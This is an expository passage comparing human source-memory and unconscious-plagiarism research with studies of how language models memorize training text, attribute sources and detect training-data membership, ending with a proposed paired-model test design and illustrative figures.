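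Tenpenny and colleagues also checked endings that several of their invented words happened to share, such as -on, and found no sign that participants favored them. But in Marsh and colleagues' experiments, the examples followed deliberate rules. Students who saw these examples followed a given rule in 37% of their own words, compared with 16% for students who had seen no examples. After a delay, the figures were 21% and 17%. So even with invented material, the baseline rate can be close to zero for whole words and much higher for their parts.

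### Forced answers and scoring

The puzzle experiments in *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, like Brown and Murphy's, required people to give a fixed number of answers. A person who runs out of ideas may then fill the last line with one they know is someone else's. Hollins and colleagues argue that such answers may not be real source errors, so they let people stop whenever they wanted. They did not test how many errors requiring a fixed number adds.

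Rewarding people for accuracy does not eliminate the errors. Elliman describes an experiment in which Stark, Perfect and Newstead offered participants money to avoid plagiarism. Error rates fell slightly, but nobody earned the reward. 75% of participants still made at least one error when recalling their own ideas, and 92% did when trying to produce new ones.

The reported rate also depends on what researchers divide the errors by. In Hollins and colleagues' first experiment, 40 students worked in pairs to think of words beginning with given letters, such as BE. Three minutes later, each student tried to recall their own words for four of the letter pairs and their partner's words for the other four. The table shows the average number of words on each list.

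| Words on the list | Recalling own words | Recalling partner's words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.50 | 4.95 |
| From the wrong person | 0.95 | 1.63 |
| New | 1.40 | 2.13 |

Most studies of unconscious plagiarism use an output-based rate, while studies that present people with a list of ideas to judge usually calculate errors according to the original source:

output-based rate = wrong-source answers / all answers on the list

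source-based rate = one person's ideas on the wrong list / that person's ideas on either list

The students listed an average of 0.95 words from their partner as their own, which is 4% of the 24 words the partner had contributed for those letters. The output-based rate averaged 6.5%, and the source-based rate averaged 16.9%. A reader who compared the 16.9% with another study's output-based rate might mistake a difference in calculation for a large difference in memory.

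The choice can also change which error seems more common. By the output-based rate, students credited their own words to their partner much more often than they claimed their partner's words (17.4% vs. 6.5%). By the source-based rate, they misplaced 11.3% of their own words and 16.9% of their partner's, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Students remembered about twice as many of their own words as their partner's, so they had more of their own to put on the wrong list. The source-based rate adjusts for this. The output-based rate is more useful for judging how far to trust a list someone wrote.

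Error patterns also depend on the form of the test. The Psychologist describes a related study in which similarity between partners did not affect source errors when people recalled both partners' ideas at once. The researchers recommended recalling both partners' ideas together when reconstructing a past conversation, to reduce social influences on memory.

### Producing and checking

An idea has to come to mind before anyone can wrongly claim it. In their third experiment, Hollins and colleagues measured how people produce ideas separately from how they check them, and traced the effect of delay to poorer checking.

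The 81 participants worked in pairs, each naming eight examples for each of eight categories. A day or a week later, they received answer sheets with two columns. Half tried to recall their own examples and half their partner's. They wrote the examples they were trying to recall in the first column and anything else that came to mind in the second. The two columns together show what people produced, and the first shows what they accepted after checking.

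| Trying to recall | Delay | Wrong person's examples that came to mind | Number accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own examples | One day | 34.95 | 2.75 | 8% |
| Own examples | One week | 28.60 | 8.30 | 29% |
| Partner's examples | One day | 42.65 | 5.70 | 13% |
| Partner's examples | One week | 39.67 | 12.2 | 31% |

People trying to recall their own examples thought of fewer of their partner's examples after a week than after a day, but they wrongly claimed three times as many. If they had still accepted only 8% of the partner's examples that came to mind, as they did after a day, they would have claimed about two instead of eight. By contrast, more than twice as many new examples came to mind after a week as after a day.

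People were not very good at bringing only one person's examples to mind. They wrote down an average of about 35 of their partner's examples when trying to recall their partner's, and 32 of their partner's even when trying to recall their own. They had to rely mainly on checking to keep the two sets apart.

Both steps helped explain why people gave away more examples than they claimed. People thought of their own examples more often, and they were less strict about what they accepted as their partner's. The difference in strictness was clearest for new examples. After a day, people accepted 48% of the new examples they thought of when recalling their partner's, but only 17% when recalling their own. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. People expect to remember their own ideas well, so when they remember an idea poorly, they tend to credit it to someone else.

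The results also count against the theory in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* that people judge an idea's source only by how strongly they remember it. If that were true, people should mistake their partner's examples for their own more often than new ones, because they should remember their partner's more strongly. But after a day, they accepted 17% of the new examples as their own and only 8% of their partner's. Remembering something about their partner's examples, such as hearing them, probably helped people reject them. After a week, the difference between the two rates had disappeared in the group averages.

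Asking people to write everything down could change how they search their memories, and they may still have left some ideas out. But the output-based rates for claiming a partner's examples were 5.2% after a day and 16.0% after a week, close to the 5.7% and 13.4% in an earlier experiment with ordinary answer sheets.

How carefully people check also depends on the task. In *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, Landau and Marsh (1997) made a person's own solutions easier or harder to distinguish from a partner's. People claimed more of their partner's solutions as their own when the sources were harder to tell apart. This difficulty did not affect how often they repeated old solutions as new, probably because avoiding a repeat requires only item memory.

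### Guessing whose idea it was

Someone who recognizes an idea but can't remember its source may guess. In a group of four, guessing "someone else's" is usually right, because the other three people contributed most of the ideas. Hollins and colleagues found signs of this strategy in earlier experiments with groups of different sizes. When participants had contributed a larger share of the ideas, they claimed more of other people's ideas as their own and attributed fewer of their own ideas to others. Both shifts can occur even if people remember sources equally well.

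Batchelder and Riefer introduced a way to separate memory from guessing in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (1990). A multinomial model divides a judgement into steps and gives each step a probability. Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder developed a widely used version in 1996. In a simple form with two sources, "mine" and "my partner's", the model has four probabilities:

- D: the person recognizes an old idea as old
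- d: having recognized it, the person remembers whose it was
- b: the person guesses "old" about an idea they don't recognize
- g: the person guesses "mine" when they don't remember the source

In the model, D measures item memory, d measures source memory, and b and g measure response bias. The model applies to tests in which people judge old and new ideas that researchers give them, so differences in what comes to mind do not affect its estimates.

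There are two ways to claim a partner's idea by mistake. The person may recognize the idea, fail to remember its source and guess "mine", which has a probability of D × (1 − d) × g. Or they may not recognize it, guess that it is old and then guess "mine", which has a probability of (1 − D) × b × g. Adding these gives:

P(claiming a partner's idea) = g × [D(1 − d) + (1 − D)b]

Suppose Lucy and Omar both have D = 0.8 and b = 0.3. Lucy remembers the source of 60% of the ideas she recognizes and guesses "mine" 40% of the time. Her probability of claiming a partner's idea is 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 15%. Omar remembers the source of 80% of the ideas he recognizes, but guesses "mine" 69% of the time. His probability is 0.69 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3), which is also about 15%. Their plagiarism rates are the same although Omar has the better source memory. Their other answers differ:

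| Answer | Lucy (d = 0.6, g = 0.4) | Omar (d = 0.8, g = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a partner's idea "mine" | 15% | 15% |
| Calls own idea "my partner's" | 23% | 7% |
| Calls a new idea "mine" | 12% | 21% |
| Calls a new idea "my partner's" | 18% | 9% |

The test includes new ideas to measure guessing, because nobody can remember the source of an idea they have never met. Lucy and Omar each call 30% of the new ideas old, which gives b. Of every 30 new ideas called old, Lucy claims 12 and Omar about 21, which gives g. They each call 86% of the old ideas old, so D is (0.86 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.8. That leaves d as the only unknown in the formula.

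### Assumptions behind the estimates

In this simple version, people can fail to recognize an idea as old, but they never recognize that it is new. Bayen and colleagues add a probability that people do know an idea is new, perhaps because they are sure they would have remembered it.

Menon and Woodward (2007), in *A Comparison of One-High-Threshold and Two-High-Threshold Multinomial Models …*, tested how much this assumption matters. They simulated answers from known probabilities, then analyzed them under right and wrong assumptions. In one case, the simulated people recognized 60% of the new items as new, and the true value of d was 0.60 for every source. An analysis that assumed 30% gave 0.57 for two of the three sources. One that assumed 90% gave those two sources a d of 1.00, or perfect source memory, and lowered their D from 0.67 to 0.40. Both analyses passed a standard test of model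 fit, so a good fit does not guarantee accurate estimates of memory. The estimates of source guessing stayed accurate throughout.

Critics have also questioned whether recognition is all or nothing. Signal detection models instead treat memory evidence as a matter of degree and assume that people set a cutoff for each answer. In *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) answered one such critic by arguing that their model was a good approximation. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* later reported five experiments that changed people's response bias in different ways. Both types of model measured these as changes in bias, which supports using either to separate bias from memory.

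A person can have a low value of d and still have stored information about the source. In Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory* (2021), 146 participants heard words from two speakers. They first judged the source of each word from its printed form, then heard it in both voices, one after the other, and judged again. After correction for guessing, source memory was better in the second test, especially when the speakers were similar. People had therefore stored information about some sources that they could not retrieve from the printed word alone.

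### Simulated guessers

Guessing might also explain the errors more simply. If people think of common answers during the group session and again at the test, they will produce some of each other's answers without remembering them. Lange and Hollins tested this with a simulation.

Pairs of people took turns using their bodies to represent 15 shapes, such as the letters A and X. Even during this session, people repeated about 10% of their partner's actions. The researchers excluded actions that both partners had performed, because these have no single correct source. The next day, some participants tried to repeat their own actions and others tried to repeat their partner's. The analysis covered 37 people.

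For each participant, a computer program then drew the same number of actions at random, choosing common ones more often. The program had no information about what that participant had done or watched. Over 500 runs, it made about as many source errors as the real participants did, so the error count alone was consistent with pure guessing. But the program did not match the number of correct actions or new ones, so guessing could not explain people's performance as a whole.

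When the researchers made the program more likely to draw the participant's own actions, as if the participant remembered them, it matched the results for recalling one's own actions much better. The same change made it fail badly at recalling the partner's actions, because it produced too many of the participant's own. Lange and Hollins then had it discard the actions it drew first, to imitate someone who rejects strong memories as probably their own. This reduced the source errors but mostly replaced them with new actions, whereas real participants recalled more of their partner's actions than they made errors of either kind.

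Pure guessing came close to matching the results for recalling a partner's actions only when the researchers cut the list of possible actions from an average of 24 per shape to about four. Four is implausibly few, since each pair had been asked to perform eight actions for every shape. Lange and Hollins concluded that people probably also use remembered details, such as what they saw their partner do, to tell a partner's action from a new one.

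## Can the source of a text be read from the model itself?

A user can ask a language model where an idea came from, just as a psychologist can ask a person, and researchers can also look for the answer in the model's probabilities and internal activity. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the Space Needle opened in 1962. The date might come from an earlier message from the user, a web page that a search tool supplied, or training. The message and the web page are part of the text the model processes as it answers, while what it learned in training is only in its parameters. A model may be able to identify one of these sources but not another.

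### Words from the conversation

In psychology, reality monitoring means distinguishing memories of things people perceived from memories of things they imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models from the Gemma and Llama families a version of a test used with humans. In some trials the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second, while in others it received only the first word and had to generate a second. The model then judged whether the second word had been supplied or it had generated the word itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

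When the question came straight after each pair, every model was right about all the words it had generated. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48% for a small Gemma model to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. Many of the errors occurred when a model wrote a different word instead of repeating the supplied one, so it is unclear what the right answer about the source would be.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about source, and the advantage reversed. On average, they correctly identified the source of 66% of the supplied words and 48% of the words they had generated. Feedback after each answer changed the pattern again.

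| | Supplied words | Self-generated words |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Response bias could account for much of the reversal. A model that can't tell the sources apart but answers "supplied" 70% of the time will correctly label about 70% of the supplied words and 30% of its own. When Ranjan and colleagues separated bias from discrimination, most models without feedback showed almost no ability to tell the sources apart. In 376 of 400 conversations, one version of Gemma mislabeled every word it had generated. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring the equivalent of about 84% accuracy for an unbiased judge in the shorter conversations. The researchers argue that the advantage for supplied words fits the source monitoring framework, in which memories of perceived things contain more sensory detail, but a habit of answering "supplied" would produce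 the same advantage.

Feedback did not reliably help. Llama 3.3 70B got slightly better at telling the sources apart in the shorter conversations, but it became more confident when wrong than when right. The smallest Gemma model began to swap the two answers. Across all six models in the delayed test, confidence had almost no relation to accuracy.

The delay in this experiment consists of other text, not hours or days, and the model may still be able to look up the earlier words. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) concludes that nine models keep no running count of the evidence for a belief and instead estimate it again from the text in front of them. Judgements about source may work the same way, in which case they would depend on how much of the conversation remains. Ranjan and colleagues left the limit on conversation length at the software's default, so the program may have cut off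 the earliest words in longer conversations. The experiment also doesn't test memory of training, because every word tested had appeared in the conversation.

### A supplied document or training

Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt. If a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the answer can show which source the model used. If both give 1962 as the date, the answer is the same whichever source the model used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for a difference between these two cases.

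The researchers ran each model twice on the same request, once with a passage and once without it, and compared the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt. They reduced the difference at each selected layer to a single number, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

Yu and colleagues measured success with the AUC, the probability that a random training passage ranks above a random unseen one (0.5 is chance). On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95 for nine models, while methods based on the passages' probabilities reached at most 0.60. On another set, MIMIR, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55 for the three models tested.

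Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to MIMIR's design, which they describe as taking training texts and unseen texts from different collections. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, instead say that both groups come from the Pile, the training texts from its training part and the unseen texts from its test part, so the two should be very similar. A difference between collections should also make the groups easier to separate, not harder.

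The classifier may have succeeded on WikiMIA by picking up differences in date, since the benchmark's training passages date from before March 2017 and its supposedly unseen ones from after February 2018. Matching the passages by topic lowered the AUC only slightly, but it doesn't remove differences in date. The labels are also doubtful, because the models came out in 2024 and may well have trained on Wikipedia pages from 2018. Wrong labels could also explain the failure on MIMIR, since the models' developers have not published their training data.

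Even a reliable signal of this kind would show only that the model had trained on the document. The model might still take the date from the copy in its prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to identify the source of any single answer. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) makes a related point about internal activity that predicts whether a model will follow a document or its memory. Even if altering that activity changes the answer, the model may not ordinarily use it to choose. The study therefore swaps this activity between prompts that present the same kind of claim with high and low authority, to test whether the naturally occurring differences in activity affect the choice.

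### Judging whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means judging from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this for classifiers, including ones trained on hospital records. They trained a second model to recognize how a classifier's predictions on its training records differ from its predictions on other records.

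For language models, most methods calculate a score from the probabilities of a text's tokens and classify the text as training data if the score passes a threshold. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes several such scores. The simplest is the loss, which tends to be lower for training text. Since the loss is also low for predictable text, some methods subtract the loss of a reference model. Others divide the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text compresses well.

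Suppose a novelist uses such a score to accuse a company of training on her book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that the score proves nothing unless she can show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning a low probability of flagging her book if the company had not trained on it. Measuring this rate directly would require retraining the company's model without the book, which an outsider can't do.

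She could instead test the model on books published after its training data ended, but these differ from hers in subject and vocabulary. Al Sahili and colleagues describe work by Meeus and colleagues showing that, in some popular test sets, a classifier can separate the two groups almost perfectly by counting words, without using the model. She could also compare the published book with her unpublished drafts. But other people quote and review published books, and the model may have trained on those quotations and reviews even if it never trained on the book. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found a similar problem in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, where the tests often classified examples as training data when they only resembled it.

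Zhang, Das and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid this problem. One is the rank of a canary among all the strings that could have been in its place. If a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article, there are a billion possible numbers, which limits the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

Here N is the number of possibilities and k is the lowest rank that still counts as a detection. If the newspaper accepts any rank in the first 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most one in a million. The newspaper has to choose the number at random before publication. A watermark, which is a random pattern added to a whole text, works on the same principle. The third kind of evidence, extracting a long passage from the model, needs no preparation.

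### Tests with a known answer

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, had the comparison model that the novelist lacks. They repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, covering 50 billion tokens, and replaced a small part of the data with documents of their own. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they inserted one at random. The Allen Institute's original model was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements, so it served as the OUT model.

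For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. But when the researchers set one threshold for all kinds of document, so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, the test would flag about 103 documents, and only about four of them would be training text. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%. Methods with no reference model were barely better than chance.

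The experiment also shows why a higher probability is weak evidence of storage. Training on a scientific paper made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, on average, beyond the change in its partner paper. But papers the researchers never inserted also became more predictable, by about 4% per token. So the model learned more about papers in general than about the specific paper.

Small effects add up over a collection. With 13 pairs of inserted and unseen documents, a test with a 5% false-positive rate had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was another official model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was a copy of OLMo from before that stage. A publisher with many articles can therefore detect training more easily than a novelist with one book, but still needs comparable unseen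 articles and a close reference model. Chat training left 89% of the average effect in place.

Another test set, *OLMo-Detect* (2026), matches training texts and unseen texts on three characteristics and removes unseen texts that overlap with the training data. The best method reached an AUC of only 0.68. Mathematical texts were the easiest to detect.

Repetition should make detection easier, but results from two studies differ on how much is needed. Banaei and colleagues could detect most papers once the model had trained on them four to eight times. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of sentences from six novels in OLMo 2's training data and tried to detect the sentences from the loss alone. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. It reached 0.83 only for a small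 set of famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

The difference probably comes from the methods. Banaei and colleagues tested whole documents, inserted them late in training and had a nearly identical model for comparison. Nik Khah tested sentences of 10 to 16 words without such a model. Averaging over the tokens of a longer text reduces noise more, and a good comparison model removes the effect of some texts being easier than others.

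Nik Khah also compared losses on the same sentences between two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training data contain different numbers of copies of each sentence. Within each novel, the family with more copies of a sentence tended to predict it slightly better, but the correlation was only −0.08 for the models with about 7 billion parameters. The famous lines were common in both sets of training data, so this comparison couldn't separate the effect of repetition from other effects of fame.

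The choice of unseen text can also inflate the results. Nik Khah made unseen sentences by changing one word of a real one. The models preferred the original in more than 90% of cases, but the preference was about as strong when the original had appeared once as when it had appeared a hundred times. They were therefore responding to the original author's better choice of word, not to a stored copy. Keeping the famous lines the same but replacing the altered sentences with newly written ones raised the AUC for those lines from 0.83 to 0.94.

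Detection works much better when a model has recently trained on a small collection. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared it with the original GPT-2. They looked at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted wrongly, since training can raise the probability of the correct token without making it the most likely one. Their test detected 66.3% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. That result may be useful to a company checking its own fine-tuned model, but it is little evidence that the test could detect a web page from pretraining.

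### Training a model to cite its sources

A developer could also store the source along with the text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and taught a model to produce that identifier when answering a question.

Researchers created 100,000 documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, such as where someone worked or studied. Each document had an identifier that combined the first three letters of the people's last names, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents with their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite a source, and tested it on the other half.

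Putting the identifier only at the start or end of a document didn't work, probably because the model linked it to the whole document and not to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers, so it got both the answer and the source right for about 42% of the questions.

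The last names in the identifiers may have helped. When the researchers used random eight-digit numbers instead, the model cited the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. That is still far above chance with 100,000 documents, so the model had learned links between facts and documents. The program let it produce only existing identifiers, which prevented invented citations but not wrong ones.

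Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another version added less text by putting the identifier once at the end, but the model then had to write out the rest of the document before citing it. Both versions also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Documents with more facts were harder to cite.

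These documents were much simpler than real training data. Each fact appeared in only one document, so the correct citation was also the only possible source. In real data, the date of the Space Needle appears on many pages, and a model could cite one that supports its answer even if removing that page from training would not have changed the answer. An answer that a model works out from several documents has no single source. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using the method only for selected sources, such as Wikipedia, which would reduce the overhead but leave most of the training data without identifiers.

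### What models report about themselves

Some experiments suggest that models can report facts about their own training without identifiers of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the diaries of invented people, each with one to eight entries, then asked the models to recall all of one person's entries. Small models recalled an apparently random number, but larger models trained on enough diaries usually recalled the right number, even when the entries had been separate training documents.

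This shows that a model can gather what it learned from several documents and stop at the right point. But each entry began with a title such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", so its source was part of the text. Most web pages don't repeat their origin in this way. The models also had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them on similar questions about other people.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe another positive result. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Random weights are hard to guess, so this is better evidence of self-knowledge than a plausible explanation of the choices would be. However, the models reported what they had learned to do, not which documents they had learned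 it from.

Reports about whether an answer comes from memory or from the prompt are closer to the question of source. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that contradicted a learned fact, for example by suggesting that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each answer was present in a model's internal activity and sorted the results into three groups. After 30 examples, the model had to predict the group for a new prompt. Llama 3 70B predicted the correct group 46% of the time for the remembered answer and 54% for the contradictory one.

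Singh and colleagues tested whether this requires access to internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt. It scored 50% and 55%. The strength of a memory may depend partly on how common a name is, so a model could make the same predictions by recognizing famous names. The same problem arises when a person guesses the source of an idea from what usually happens instead of remembering it.

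Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Lindsey (2025), in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had altered their internal activity to introduce a concept. The prompt contains no information about such a change. But a model might detect only that something is unusual, without recognizing that the change was internal. The researchers therefore added trials in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept and left its internal activity unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as internal changes. Even when the researchers offered "a change to the prompt" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably tell prompt changes from internal ones.

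These results weaken the evidence that models can observe their own states, but they don't prove that no model can. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on the Claude model that Lindsey had used, and they expect that developers could train models to distinguish the two kinds of change. They also point out that detecting an internal state is different from identifying its origin. A model might correctly report that 1962 is strongly present in its internal activity without being able to tell whether the date came from training or from its prompt.

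## How would a source-memory test for language models work, and where does the analogy fail?

A model's account of where its answer came from is weak evidence, and so is a person's. Psychologists therefore also control what information people hear and compare those who heard it with those who didn't. Researchers can do the same with models. Several have borrowed ideas from human memory research, though usually one at a time.

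### Comparisons researchers have drawn

Zhang and colleagues based counterfactual memorization on psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory. The measure captures only part of that distinction, because a high score doesn't show that a model stored anything about the occasion when it trained on a text. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) notes that people value language models largely for their semantic memory.

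Yu and colleagues compared a model's internal activity with and without a document. They called this method Computational Reality Monitoring, although it uses none of the features, such as sensory detail, that people use to judge where a memory came from. Ranjan and colleagues stayed closer to the human studies by giving models the same kind of word-pair task that people had completed.

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) describes tests of item memory. The recognition test checked whether a model could distinguish a training example from a new one, and the recall test checked whether it could complete a training example from part of it. Even small models did better at recognition than people had in a similar experiment from 1967. Most models needed three exposures for nearly perfect recall, but further training on other text damaged recall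 much more than recognition.

*Memory in humans and deep language models* (Raccah, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed an experiment in which 50 people listened to a 965-word story and another 50 did not. Both groups then read short extracts from the story and guessed the last word of each. The difference between the groups measures memory for the story, just as the difference between IN and OUT models measures memory for a text. The listeners did better, and their advantage tended to be larger for words that GPT-2 predicted poorly from context.

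However, similar results can have different causes. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave the model GPT-J a list of 20 facts and found that its recall shared several features with human recall. GPT-J has no separate memory system, and Janik argues that the resemblance comes from patterns the model learned from human writing, not from its design.

In *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) regard "memorization" as a technical term that bears little resemblance to the human process. They point out that an actor sets out to memorize a script, whereas training treats the texts a model memorizes no differently from the rest. They still consider imperfect metaphors useful for finding out where models differ from people. Their point about intention does little to weaken a comparison with unconscious plagiarism,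 because people who plagiarize unconsciously didn't set out to memorize anything either. Their point that models lack feelings matters more, because people judge the source of an idea partly by whether it feels familiar.

### Matching the designs

The table pairs four features of psychology experiments with their nearest counterparts for models. These pairings are inferences from how the experiments work, not published findings.

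| Experiments with people | Experiments with models |
|---|---|
| People who never heard the ideas | OUT models |
| Invented words | Canaries |
| The ideas that come to mind, and those a person reports | The model's probabilities, and its output after filtering |
| Identifying a word more easily without repeating it | Giving a text a higher probability without reproducing it |

An OUT model is a better baseline than a person who missed the session, because it can share everything with the IN model except the text being tested. Neither baseline is zero, since models could still complete many passages after Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy. People who recognize an idea may leave it out, which hides some of the effect of hearing it. This problem doesn't arise when a base model continues a passage, but it does when researchers tell a chat-trained model to be original.

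A model is unlikely to produce invented words or canaries by chance, but the kind of invented text affects the result. In *Train Once, Answer All*, canaries made of rare tokens left a stronger trace than ones made of random tokens. An experiment about copying prose should therefore use invented prose rather than strings of digits.

Hollins and colleagues asked people to write down everything that came to mind and mark which ideas belonged on the list. Researchers can calculate the probability a model assigns to a passage, whether or not the passage appears in the output. The analogy is weaker for the checking stage, because a filter compares the output with a list of texts, while a person infers the source from memory. Ippolito and colleagues showed that a filter for exact matches lets near-copies through. A refusal by a chat-trained model more closely resembles human checking, because the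 refusal and the stored text both come from the model's parameters.

The last pairing links Tenpenny and colleagues' result for invented words with the Hubble models, which gave some passages a higher probability before they could reproduce them. Identifying a word and producing it are separate tasks for people and may rely on different kinds of memory, but in a model the same probabilities determine both how a passage scores and how often the model produces it. Anyone who samples often enough will therefore eventually get the passage.

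### A combined test

Suppose researchers write 1,000 common passages and 1,000 invented ones, each about 60 words long. One common passage explains how to return shoes to a shop, and one invented passage describes a lighthouse keeper named Orsel Vint who pays his rent in painted eggs. The researchers also write a brief for each passage, such as "a shop's returns policy" or "a story about a lighthouse keeper".

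Researchers divide each set of passages at random, then add one half to the training data of model A and the other half to that of model B. The two models are otherwise the same. Every passage therefore has one model that trained on it (IN) and one that didn't (OUT). If model A is better in general, it will do better on both halves, and its advantage will mostly cancel out when IN and OUT results are compared across all the passages.

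The researchers also have to check that the training data contains neither the omitted passages nor near-duplicates, which Cooper and colleagues count as exposure. Even carefully invented passages can fail this check. When Nik Khah changed one word in each of 12 famous lines, two of the results were versions that people had already written. Training on scattered fragments can also be enough for a model to reproduce a passage. In a replication of Liu and colleagues' work, the model in *Train Once, Answer All* completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word without having trained on any of them verbatim.

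The researchers can remove anything similar to the invented passages from the training data. They can't remove every returns policy, but both models train on the same ones, so the comparison still measures the effect of adding one more.

The test also needs to control for the number of copies and the difficulty of the text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for ordinary prose. The researchers scored book excerpts with a model trained only on web text and discarded duplicates, outliers and excerpts that the model had already memorized. They divided the rest into 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts and repeated each excerpt between 1 and 128 times, depending on its group. All the groups were about equally hard for the web-trained model to predict, so differences between them should mostly reflect repetition.

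Adding passages can have side effects. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) replaces other training examples with canaries to keep the total amount of training the same, so adding more canaries also changes the mixture of data. It therefore keeps one set of canaries fixed and varies the others to see whether memory for the fixed set changes. In the combined test, models A and B should receive equal numbers of passages with equal numbers of copies.

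Both models then receive identical chat training, which includes none of the passages, and complete three tasks:

- Continuation: the researchers supply the first 20 words of a passage and check whether the model reproduces the rest. They also calculate the probability of the real continuation.
- Original writing: the researchers supply only the brief and ask for something new that repeats no existing text. They count an output as a repeat if it shares at least eight consecutive words with the passage.
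- Judgement: the researchers show the model the whole passage and ask whether it was in the training data.

Each test begins in a new conversation, so a passage shown in the judgement task can't affect the original writing. Psychologists can't clear a person's memory between tasks, so they have to choose the order carefully.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Each percentage comes from 1,000 tests, one per passage. "Exposed" means the model trained on the passage, and the excess is the exposed rate minus the unexposed rate.

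| Task | Passages | Reproduced, exposed | Reproduced, unexposed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Common | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Continuation | Invented | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Original writing | Common | 24% | 22% | 2 points |
| Original writing | Invented | 3% | 0% | 3 points |

Counting matches in the continuation task would overstate how many common passages the models copied, because they would have completed most of those passages anyway. The models matched twice as many common passages as invented ones, but the excess over what they would have matched anyway is almost four times as large for the invented passages.

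In original writing, the 2-point excess for the common passages could easily be chance, but the 3-point excess for the invented ones probably isn't. With 1,000 tests in each group, the margin of error is about 4 points for the common passages and 1 point for the invented ones. Training more pairs of models would show how much the results vary between training runs.

The judgement task needs a different calculation, because a model that always answers "seen" would be right about every exposed passage. Signal detection models use two measures:

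discrimination: d′ = z(exposed passages called "seen") − z(unexposed passages called "seen")

response bias: c = −½ × [z(exposed passages called "seen") + z(unexposed passages called "seen")]

Here z converts a percentage to a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model's answers don't distinguish exposed passages from unexposed ones. The model tends to answer "seen" when c is negative and "not seen" when c is positive.

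| Passages | Called "seen", exposed | Called "seen", unexposed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 74% | 0.20 | −0.74 |
| Invented | 45% | 15% | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The models correctly label as "seen" 80% of the common passages they were trained on and only 45% of the invented ones, yet they are much better at distinguishing trained from untrained passages when the passages are invented. They label most of the common passages "seen" whether or not they were trained on them, perhaps because the wording is familiar.

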